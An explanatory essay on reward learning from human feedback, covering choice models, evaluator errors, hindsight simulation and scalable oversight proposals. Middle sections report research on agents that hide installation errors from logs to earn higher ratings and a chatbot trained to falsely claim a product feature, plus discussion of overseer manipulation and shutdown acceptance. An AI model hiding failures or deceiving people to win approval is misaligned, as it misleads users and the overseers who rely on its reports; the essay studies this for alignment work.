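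When people's answers differ from their actions, data on both cannot settle which an agent should follow. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a learner can explain the difference as a good objective with weak self-control or as a selfish objective with flattering answers, and both explanations fit everything the person says and does. Somebody has to decide which influences count as mistakes. The person could help by comparing their answer with their action and saying which they would prefer the agent to follow. But that is another hypothetical question, and people may answer it in a way that flatters them too.

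Some of the economists' remedies would still be worth trying on clips. A designer could tell passengers that their answers will determine how the car drives them home, and could show the extra minutes that a careful route takes. Passengers could also rate both clips and real rides on ordinary roads, so that a learner could estimate the bias in the clips and correct for it in other situations. But the bias can vary widely between situations. People overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by about a fifth, while the people with real money in the shock experiment kept eight times what others had said they would keep. A correction that works for gentle bends could be far too small for a choice between the passenger's safety and a cyclist's.

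## How well do people judge an agent's trajectory?

A person's honest judgement of a clip can mislead the learner even if it matches how they would choose in reality. The choice model may misrepresent what they were responding to, their mistakes may follow a pattern, or the clip may leave out something they care about. In each case, the learner builds the error into the reward model as if it were part of what the person wants.

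### Judging the outcome or the decision

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

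regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the highest return the agent could still obtain from state s. The probability of a preference follows the same formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the return.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and earns 50 for reaching its destination, five moves away. Its highest possible score from there is 45. In clip A it drives two squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin worth 1 point. In clip B it drives two squares towards the destination.

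| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
| Best return from the end of the clip | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, if people sum rewards | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being preferred, if people judge by regret | 5% | 95% |

The two models disagree because only regret accounts for what happens after the clip. Knox and colleagues give an example that matters more for safety. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, since the scrape is the only damage in either, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

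To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. After practising driving the van, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers discarded data from people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average penalty (−log P) of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. When two pairs of routes had the same difference in summed reward, people's answers still depended on how much each route improved the van's position.

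Regret predicted people's answers modestly better than summed reward. A penalty of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer the person chose, while summed reward gave about 54 per cent. No model could reach 100 per cent, because an answer of "same" carries a penalty of at least 0.69 under any model. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, so their test did not favour the model, but they did tell participants what everything in the game was worth.

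The choice of model also affected how well the agents drove. When the researchers trained reward models on small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. On large sets, both always led to near-optimal driving. The summed-reward model did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to improve it. Without that batch, its agent did worse than one that moved at random.

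### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what follows if people answer by regret and the learner reads their answers as sums of rewards. The learner will then attribute to each step a reward equal to minus its regret, which without chance is

R(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is the shaping formula from earlier, with V\* as the bonus, so an agent that learned these numbers exactly would still behave well in the environment where it learned them.

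Scores based on V\* could be wrong in a different environment, because V\* depends on the environment. If the best route to a goal crosses a bridge, each step towards the bridge gets a good score. If the bridge then closes, those steps keep their scores although they no longer lead to the goal.

The learned rewards may also be off by a constant, because comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the zero point. Knox and colleagues show why this matters in tasks that end on success. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. A learner that assumes people judge by regret avoids this problem, because adding the constant changes which route is best and therefore the regrets.

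One argument for hypothetical questions is also weaker if people judge by regret. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons of fragments that can start anywhere reveal the reward of every possible step, but they assumed that people sum rewards. With regret, a shaping bonus cancels out of every answer, so no number of fragments can reveal whether the reward includes one. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify the best behaviour in the environment where people gave them. That is enough for an agent that stays in that environment, but hypothetical questions are most useful for agents that will leave it.

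When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action, so luck doesn't affect it. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return but also some regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Answers about return show that winning is better than losing, and answers about regret show that one shouldn't buy the ticket. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) suggests deliberately collecting both kinds of answer.

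### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly propose keeping the choice model and changing how people answer. They taught participants the delivery game and its rewards, then tried several ways of moving participants' answers towards summed reward or regret.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Significant shift towards summed reward? | Significant shift towards regret? |
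|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

The first method works only if the designer already knows the reward function, so it just shows that people's answers can shift. The third is closer to real use, since a designer could train people on an invented game before asking about the real task. But people who had learned to calculate regret in the delivery game applied it no more than the control group did in a later spaceship game. They reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to add up rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. There was also less room for improvement, because people without this training already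 answered largely in line with regret.

Rewording the question is the easiest method. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes, rather than the ordinary "Which path do you prefer?", moved people slightly towards summed reward. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, to make them think about where the van ended up. This unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret. A designer who rewords a question therefore has to test how the new wording changes people's answers.

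Most of these changes led to better reward models. Teaching people to add up rewards in the original game led to a worse one, even though they followed the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. People can follow a choice model perfectly and still give answers that contain too little information about the right behaviour.

The tests of people's answers also treat each answer as a separate data point, though most participants gave about 50. Each group had nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have had a large effect on the results.

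A more basic objection is that the training may change the preference it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This was true almost by design in their experiment, because the researchers had assigned the reward function and everyone knew the penalty for hitting a sheep. A passenger has no assigned reward function, and if she hasn't yet decided how much she minds being in the wrong lane before an exit, a question about immediate outcomes may lead her to decide that she doesn't mind.

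Arguably, no wording is neutral. Even asking people which path they "prefer" steers their answers, in a direction the designer doesn't know. People may also adjust their answers without prompting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025) in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

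Training people makes most sense when the designer knows the objective and only needs them to apply it, as in the apple game. When the designer wants to discover what somebody wants, it seems safer to ask a plain question, fit both choice models to some of the answers and keep the model that better predicts the rest. Asking for reasons would also help, because people can give the same preference whether they say "it hit the wall" or "it was about to hit the wall", but only the second reason shows that they were looking beyond the end of the clip. The reasons that Kazantzidis and colleagues collected can't be used to make this distinction because they were answers to a fixed question about safety.

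### Errors that look like indifference

Both models assume that people err at random, and less often when the difference is large. The usual form of this assumption, the *Boltzmann* model, adds a rationality parameter β to the formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. When clip A's return is 1 higher than clip B's, they choose A 52 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, 73 per cent if β is 1, and 99 per cent if β is 5. The Bradley-Terry formula used so far is the case where β is 1.

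The model is popular partly because it assumes little. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Jeon and colleagues (2020) justified it by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the choice rules that yield equally good choices on average, it is the most random, so it adds no further assumptions about how people err. The model is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about a person's mistakes, but this justification is not evidence that people make mistakes in this way.

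Comparisons alone can't reveal β. A person with a β of 2 who sees a difference of 1 gives the same answers as a person with a β of 1 who sees a difference of 2. If β is the same for every question, not knowing it affects only the scale of the rewards, which is harmless. If β varies between questions, the learner can get the person's priorities wrong.

For example, suppose a passenger dislikes a minute's delay and a hard jolt equally, so that each lowers the return of a ride by 1. The clips include a clock, so delays are obvious and her β for them is 2. Jolts are hard to see on a screen, and her β for them is 0.5. If two rides differ only by a minute's delay, she picks the quicker one 88 per cent of the time. If they differ only by a hard jolt, she picks the smoother one 62 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer that a delay lowers the return by 2 and a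 jolt by 0.5, making delays seem four times as bad as jolts. Further answers will only increase its confidence in this estimate, and the car will drive fast and roughly as a result.

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that a realistic model of feedback has to differ between people, between contexts and over time. An expert can judge situations that a novice can't, a doctor may check a machine's output more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant, and anyone may lose energy or motivation during a long session. The article is a position paper with no new data, so it gives reasons why the Boltzmann model is probably wrong but doesn't measure the size of the error. The benchmark B-Pref simulates judges who make mistakes, skip pairs and give extra weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady point out that these plausible failings were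 not based on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

The answers that Knox and colleagues collected are better evidence, since they depart from summed reward in a consistent direction. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) introduces a model of people who err systematically, and this model predicted people's behaviour better than the ordinary Boltzmann model did. The experiments tested how people act, including when they work alongside an AI, so they do not show how people judge clips. The paper concludes that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, we cannot rely on it to infer an unknown reward. That conclusion also applies to models of how people judge clips.

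### How much damage a wrong choice model does

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small bias in a person's behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if it occurs in exactly the wrong places. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported the theory. A designer can therefore expect a more accurate model of the person to help in ordinary cases, but a nearly correct model can still give a bad result.

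*Human irrationality* describes a case in which the inference fails. A person on a grid can head for a nearby reward or a more distant one, but looks at most four steps ahead, so they see only the nearby one and go there. A learner that assumes random error infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, even though the person never compared them. In these simulations, wrongly assuming random error harmed the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

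Similarly, if a viewer judges a clip only by its final second, because they remember it best, the learner will infer that the viewer doesn't mind what the car did earlier.

A learner may also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a robot watching someone choose a packet of peanuts in a supermarket. What the robot should infer depends on what else the person could have bought. The paper finds that some mistakes about the options do little harm, but that in the most extreme case the robot learns close to the opposite of what the person wants. Comparisons of clips largely avoid this problem because both options are on the screen. The problem can return if the person compares each clip with something they imagine, such as what a good driver would have done.

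Repeating a question corrects only random errors. If a person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90 per cent of the time. If a misleading camera angle makes them right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right 22 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help with the jolts, because 62 per cent agreement could mean that the passenger hardly cares about them or that she hardly sees them. A designer could find out which is true by sometimes asking a factual question, such as which ride had the harder jolt. If the passenger often answers wrongly, her preferences about jolts need a lower β, or the clips need to show jolts more clearly.

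People should also be able to say that they can't tell. Knox and colleagues offered this answer separately from "same" and left it out of the training data. An answer of "same" means that the two clips are equally good. If the reward model puts one clip 3 points ahead of the other, that answer carries a penalty of 1.55, and training pulls the two returns together. Someone who answered "same" because they couldn't make out a blurred clip would therefore train the model to treat a good ride and a bad one as equal. Leaving out the "can't tell" answers avoids this error but, as with DROPJ's labellers, also leaves out many of the hardest cases.

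### What the evaluator cannot see

A "can't tell" option helps people who know they are missing something. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people guess at what they missed. In its model, a person sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares trajectories by the average return they expect under that belief. The ordinary algorithm treats these comparisons as if the person had seen everything, so it learns to reward whatever looks good to them.

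In one of their examples, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The person sees only a log. The agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA, and loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. The person dislikes this, so the agent loses 1 more point for hiding a failure.

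If the log shows that the driver was installed but contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A person who considers these equally likely values the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so this person values a hidden failure more highly than an open one, although its return is lower. If the installation succeeds half of the time, the averages are as follows.

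| What the agent does | True return | Return as it appears to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. People overestimate the agent's behaviour by more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, and the agent scores higher as a result. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because the reward model gives higher scores to logs that show no errors.

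Making the person more suspicious solves only part of the problem. With these numbers, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the person thinks that a silent log conceals a failure more than five times in six. But a suspicious person also distrusts an agent that stopped for good reason. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. If the person is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure, they value stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at CUDA at −2.5, which is the attempt's true value. Training then selects an agent that attempts CUDA even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up some real value to keep people from underestimating it.

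Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes a person who calculates averages correctly and errs only at random, and they expect real people to do no better. Their own tests used a simulated person. They cite Denison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) for evidence from trained systems, who found language models that learned to mislead evaluators with limited information or time.

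A learner can recover the true returns, up to a constant, if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows the person's beliefs, that is, how likely they consider each explanation of everything they might see.
2. The person follows the Boltzmann model, applied to the returns they expect, and answers an unlimited number of comparisons.
3. No change to the reward function, apart from one that adds the same amount to every return, leaves all of the person's expected returns as they were.

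The third condition fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. If the person considers both equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with the messages off and subtracting 100 for success with them on doesn't change the average reward for that log. The changed reward function fits every answer the person could give, but an agent trained on it would always switch the messages off. In a second example, where the agent chooses how much detail to log about a successful installation, no such change to the reward function exists, and the person's answers are sufficient.

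Lang and colleagues tried both examples in two settings each. The ordinary algorithm never found the best policy. A version given the person's beliefs found it in three of the four cases, once by luck. In the remaining case, shown in the table, its policy still hid errors. When the third condition holds, small errors in the beliefs given to the algorithm cause only small errors in the inferred returns. These beliefs are still hard to obtain, since nobody holds a belief about every line of a long log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

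Partial observation also undermines one of ReQueST's safeguards, its high-reward queries. These expose behaviour that the reward model overrates, but only if the person rates it lower. If a clip hides the fault from the person too, their rating will confirm the error, and each round of queries will make the reward model more confident in it. The most direct remedy is to make the fault visible, as OpenAI did by drawing lines that showed depth. Designers of synthesised clips may be able to add a second viewpoint, though a dynamics model trained on images from one camera cannot show anything that camera did not record.

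Where that is impossible, people can explain what they think happened. An answer such as "I assumed it had stopped after the driver" gives the learner some information about the person's beliefs, which a bare preference does not. The designer can also check the answer against the full log.

### On a screen or in the room

All the answers about delivery vans came from people looking at routes on a drawn grid. Bıyık and colleagues' participants judged both simulated tasks and a real robot arm, but the tasks differed, so their study cannot separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the task. To do that, researchers would have to show the same people the same behaviour live, on video and in simulation.

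Such a comparison might find that people make more mistakes about comfort on a screen than in the car, because a silent clip conveys speed and distance better than vibration, sound or the force of braking. A learner that assumes equal noise would then treat comfort as less important than it is. Recordings and simulations are sometimes better than seeing the behaviour live, however. Somebody standing beside a robot sees it only once and from one side, while a recording can be replayed and a simulation can show the view from above.

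An average rating could hide these effects. If half of the viewers rate a ride higher on video and the other half rate it lower by the same amount, the average will not change, but the reward model learned for each viewer will. It would be more useful to count how often people reverse their preference between two rides when they go from the clips to the real rides, and to compare this with how often they reverse it when they watch the same clips twice. Suppose a passenger reverses her preference on 15 per cent of pairs when she watches the clips again, and on 30 per cent when she takes the real rides. The first figure is ordinary inconsistency, which repeated questions can reduce. The increase comes from the change of medium or something that accompanied it, such as being in a moving car, so watching the clips again will not remove it.

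## What can be done when a person cannot judge the behaviour unaided?

A clearer clip helps only someone who knows what to look for. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that ReQueST assumes people can label what they see, and that this assumption may not hold for tasks with long chains of decisions, such as managing a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Suppose a transit planner watches a simulated dispatcher hold a bus at a stop for two minutes. She can see everything the dispatcher did, but whether holding the bus was right depends on how many people catch a connection because of it, how many miss one further down the line, and whether those who keep missing connections go back to driving.

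### Showing what happens next

One answer is to simulate the consequences and have the person judge those as well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise customers, in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

In the main test, a customer chooses among three products and needs one with a particular feature. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, while the customer has to ask. In one case the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the table did not list its resolution. A chatbot trained on feedback from the end of the conversation said that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it.

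Liang and colleagues score each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

Training rewarded the false claim because a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. The customer has not used the television yet, so their satisfaction depends on what they expect from it, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) the utility that follows. The customer's rating reflects

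E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

where b(z) is what the customer now believes. Hindsight simulation replaces b(z) with the predictions of a simulator that has not seen the conversation. The state of mind z still matters, because it determines what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how the purchase turns out.

Suppose option B has a 30 per cent chance of having 8K resolution, and a customer who buys it gains 1 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot says the resolution is unknown, so the customer buys nothing and expects 0. A dishonest one makes the customer 95 per cent sure of 8K, so they buy it and expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Immediate feedback therefore favours the dishonest chatbot. A simulator that uses the 30 per cent chance gives the purchase an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the honest chatbot scores higher, at 0.

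Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be accurate for this to work, because the chatbot cannot change the simulator's predictions by talking to the customer. The chatbot is then no longer rewarded just for raising false hopes, but an inaccurate simulator can still do harm. If it predicted a 60 per cent chance, the purchase would average 0.2 and training would favour the false claim again.

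All the feedback during training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model that played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. It judged either straight after the conversations (immediate feedback) or after receiving limited information about the outcome, such as whether the chosen product had the required feature (*partial hindsight*). The table gives the results for a chatbot built on a much smaller model, Llama-2-7B.

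| Feedback used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With the first chatbot, customers would have been much better off buying nothing every time. Hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the small model ran the simulations. An average of 0.18 is still low, although an average of 1 was impossible because sometimes no product was suitable.

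Training on immediate feedback also reduced performance outside shopping. A Llama-3-8B model's accuracy on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented facts, fell from 57 to 50 per cent after this training. After training with hindsight, it was 58 per cent.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people recruited online. Each chatbot served ten people in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

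| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Once they knew it, the first chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while the second's barely changed (p = 0.90). The first chatbot's earlier ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done.

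The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers prepared the chatbots' replies in advance, so people in the same scenario read much the same conversation. The result therefore depends more on the ten scenarios than on the 200 people. But the chatbot trained with hindsight did consistently better across the scenarios, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

The task also made consequences very easy to judge. Participants had an assigned requirement, spent no money of their own, and needed only one fact to know whether they had chosen well. That fact came from the product table, not from a simulation. The study therefore shows that a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight can serve people better, but it does not test whether people can judge simulated outcomes.

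The study also did not test training on people's own feedback. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 70 per cent, and a majority vote does not show how much individuals differ.

Partial hindsight can fail to reveal that a customer had a better option. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A had for $950 and option B for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, and hindsight would confirm that its racks were adjustable. It would not reveal that B would have saved the customer $180, so the feedback would not train the chatbot to mention B. This is again a problem of partial observation, but of the consequences rather than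 the conversation. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with *oracle hindsight*, which reveals all the outcome information and would expose the omission.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. With a discount factor of γ, someone who sees N steps of consequences can misjudge the difference between two returns by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. This formula covers only the error from stopping early, not the simulator's wrong predictions, which become more likely as the simulation gets longer. For the bus network, where passengers may take months to change their habits, both kinds of error could be large. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulation than theirs.

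### Giving the judge an assistant

Even an accurate simulation of a bus network for a year would produce more data than the planner could read. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with a method that helps people evaluate complex behaviour, and one of their two candidates is *recursive reward modelling*. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe it as follows:

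1. Train an agent on a task simple enough for a person to judge alone.
2. Let this agent help the person judge a harder task, and train a second agent on those judgements.
3. Let the second agent help with a harder task still, and continue in the same way.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To train it directly, someone would have to read every draft in full. Instead, AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so a person can train the assistants by judging their work. The person then uses the assistants' reports to decide which draft is better.

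The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with the computer science problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer may be as hard as working it out. Leike and colleagues say the advantage returns if the agent must also explain its answer. That seems right for a mathematical proof but less certain for a bus timetable, where a wrong explanation can be as plausible as a correct one.

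Dividing up the judgement also risks leaving something out. A novelist agent that copies its plot from an existing book may get excellent reports if no assistant checks for copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for anything the division omits. The person would still have to recognise which of the second agent's objections were good.

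Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. Suppose each new agent makes mistakes in 5 per cent of cases through its own training and inherits some of its assistant's mistakes. If it inherits all of them, the error rate rises by 5 percentage points with every agent and reaches 50 per cent at the tenth. If the person and the training process catch half of the assistant's mistakes, the rate stays below 10 per cent. Leike and colleagues hope that training several agents to look for each other's mistakes will keep errors from building up. They describe the proposal as a research direction whose success is not guaranteed.

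The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that people need tools for looking inside the reward model and the agent to prevent deceptive or disastrous behaviour, even if they give enough feedback for the reward model to be accurate in familiar situations. If an assistant hides a fault, the person stops looking for it and is worse off than with no assistant.

The shopping study gives some idea of how much an assistant could affect people's judgements. One additional fact lowered their average rating of the misleading chatbot from 3.74 to 2.65. That fact was true, and the participants had no reason to doubt it, but a false fact from a trusted assistant might well have changed their ratings just as much.

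### What the person would say after thinking it over

The computer can also predict the judgement a person would reach under better conditions. In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the backflip study, proposed an *approval-directed agent*. It estimates how highly a person, the *overseer*, would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

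If a mistake in the reward model makes it seem worthwhile to cancel every night bus, a ReQueST agent cancels them. An approval-directed agent would first predict how the planner would rate cancelling them. She would presumably object, and her rating would reflect her own view of the consequences.

Christiano's follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, argues that judging actions needs far less reflection than judging outcomes. Before judging how good an entire future would be, a person might have to become much wiser and settle every question about what kind of society they want. To judge an action, they need to know only what the agent knows. Suppose that one of two boxes contains a diamond. An overseer who reflected for long enough could find out which, but the agent can act only on the evidence it has, so the overseer needs to work out only which box that evidence makes more likely.

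The essay also predicts that such an agent will accept correction. If its users have firmly told it to switch off but it believes it could serve them better by staying on, it considers how the overseer would judge disobedience and switches off unless the overseer would make an exception.

How the overseer uses the scale can change what the agent does. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −1,000 to a collapse. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent takes the detour. The ratings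 have to reflect how much better or worse the actions are, which even perfectly accurate comparisons leave out.

### Checking a judgement that nobody has made

One objection is that nobody can check the agent's prediction against a judgement that the overseer never makes. If the agent predicts that the planner would approve of a new timetable after a year's thought, but she has not thought about it for that long, her present doubts do not show that the prediction is wrong.

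In *abstract approval-direction*, the agent is trained on examples of considered judgements, so a person must actually do the reflection, perhaps in sessions of about a week with help from existing AI systems. The designer can then hold back some of these judgements and check the agent's predictions against them. At one session a week, an overseer would produce about fifty judgements a year, so the agent would have to generalise from very few examples or combine them with quicker judgements.

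This reply gives up part of the original idea, since a week of assisted thought may leave the person well short of what they would conclude in the end. It also makes the method depend on the assistants. Whether such sessions can inform a person well enough is, according to the essay, a big open question, and it gets harder as agents improve. Knowing "only what the agent knows" is easy in the two-box example, but hard when the agent has studied every bus journey of the past ten years.

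Another objection is that some actions may get high ratings because their descriptions mislead or manipulate the overseer, and an agent that searches widely enough is likely to find them. The essay reports that some researchers think this is a reason to abandon the approach. It argues in response that the agent has an incentive to influence the overseer only through the actions it shows them, not through those it carries out in the world. That narrows the problem, but a description that distorts the overseer's judgement is still dangerous.

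Christiano also suggests using the overseer's approval to guide each step of the agent's reasoning. An agent that took only approved steps would not look for mistakes in the overseer's ratings, because the overseer would not approve of the search. One commenter objected that the overseer can misjudge those steps too, so the proposal moves the errors into the judgements of reasoning without removing them.

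Long reflection may also change the person who does it. After a month with transport economists, the planner might care most about total travel time, whereas a month with disability campaigners might convince her that step-free stops come first. She could reach either view through honest reflection, so an instruction to do what she would approve of after reflection does not specify which one to follow. Christiano accepts that very long reflection could alter someone's priorities in strange ways, but replies that a few hours of thought under normal conditions are close enough to ordinary life to make this much less likely, and that people can move to more powerful forms of oversight gradually. Shorter reflection gives her views less room to diverge but also leaves her less informed.

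### First reactions to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, goes to the other extreme and asks for almost no reflection. His *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the observation that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone writing an email is not thinking about music or politics, but a question would bring their views on either to mind.

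Armstrong treats each such view as a *partial preference*, a judgement that one imagined situation is better than another. For example, a person who values honesty may think it worse for a friend to be deceived about a relationship than to know the truth. The judgement includes which situation is better and by how much, but it covers only the few things the person was thinking about.

A *one-step hypothetical* is an event that would prompt a judgement of this kind, such as a question from a friend or something on television. The person doesn't have to answer aloud. The question can be new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong wants to know how the person would react when first meeting the problem, not what they would think if they were wiser. The event has to be brief and the first of its kind in a given period, perhaps a week,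 so that an AI system can learn the person's values without having much opportunity to change them.

The full set of answers is hypothetical, because it contains the person's reaction to every question that somebody could have asked first that week, and only one question can actually come first. Armstrong says that nobody could test a person on all of these questions, and that an AI system would have to estimate the answers. A designer could check a few answers by asking different questions in different weeks, although the person's views might change in between.

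Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary between morning, midday and evening, and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. Averaging all the answers is the simplest way to summarise them, but it gives the evening answers too little weight if they are higher and fewer. With four morning answers of 4 and one evening answer of 8, the plain average is 4.8, while weighting morning and evening equally gives 6. One could also decide to trust the person's evening self, or decide that the word "handmade" produces only a passing warm feeling.

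Armstrong expects to get one or two answers before the questions change how the person feels about the violin, so he suggests learning general patterns from other purchases. For example, if the person usually values things 50% more in the evening, a morning answer of 4 suggests an evening answer of 6. One reader, commenting on the example, questioned whether the later answers are the spoiled ones, since opinions usually improve when people think for longer. Armstrong's proposal and Christiano's differ mainly on this point. Keeping the questions brief protects people from being led, but it also records reactions they might drop after a minute's thought.

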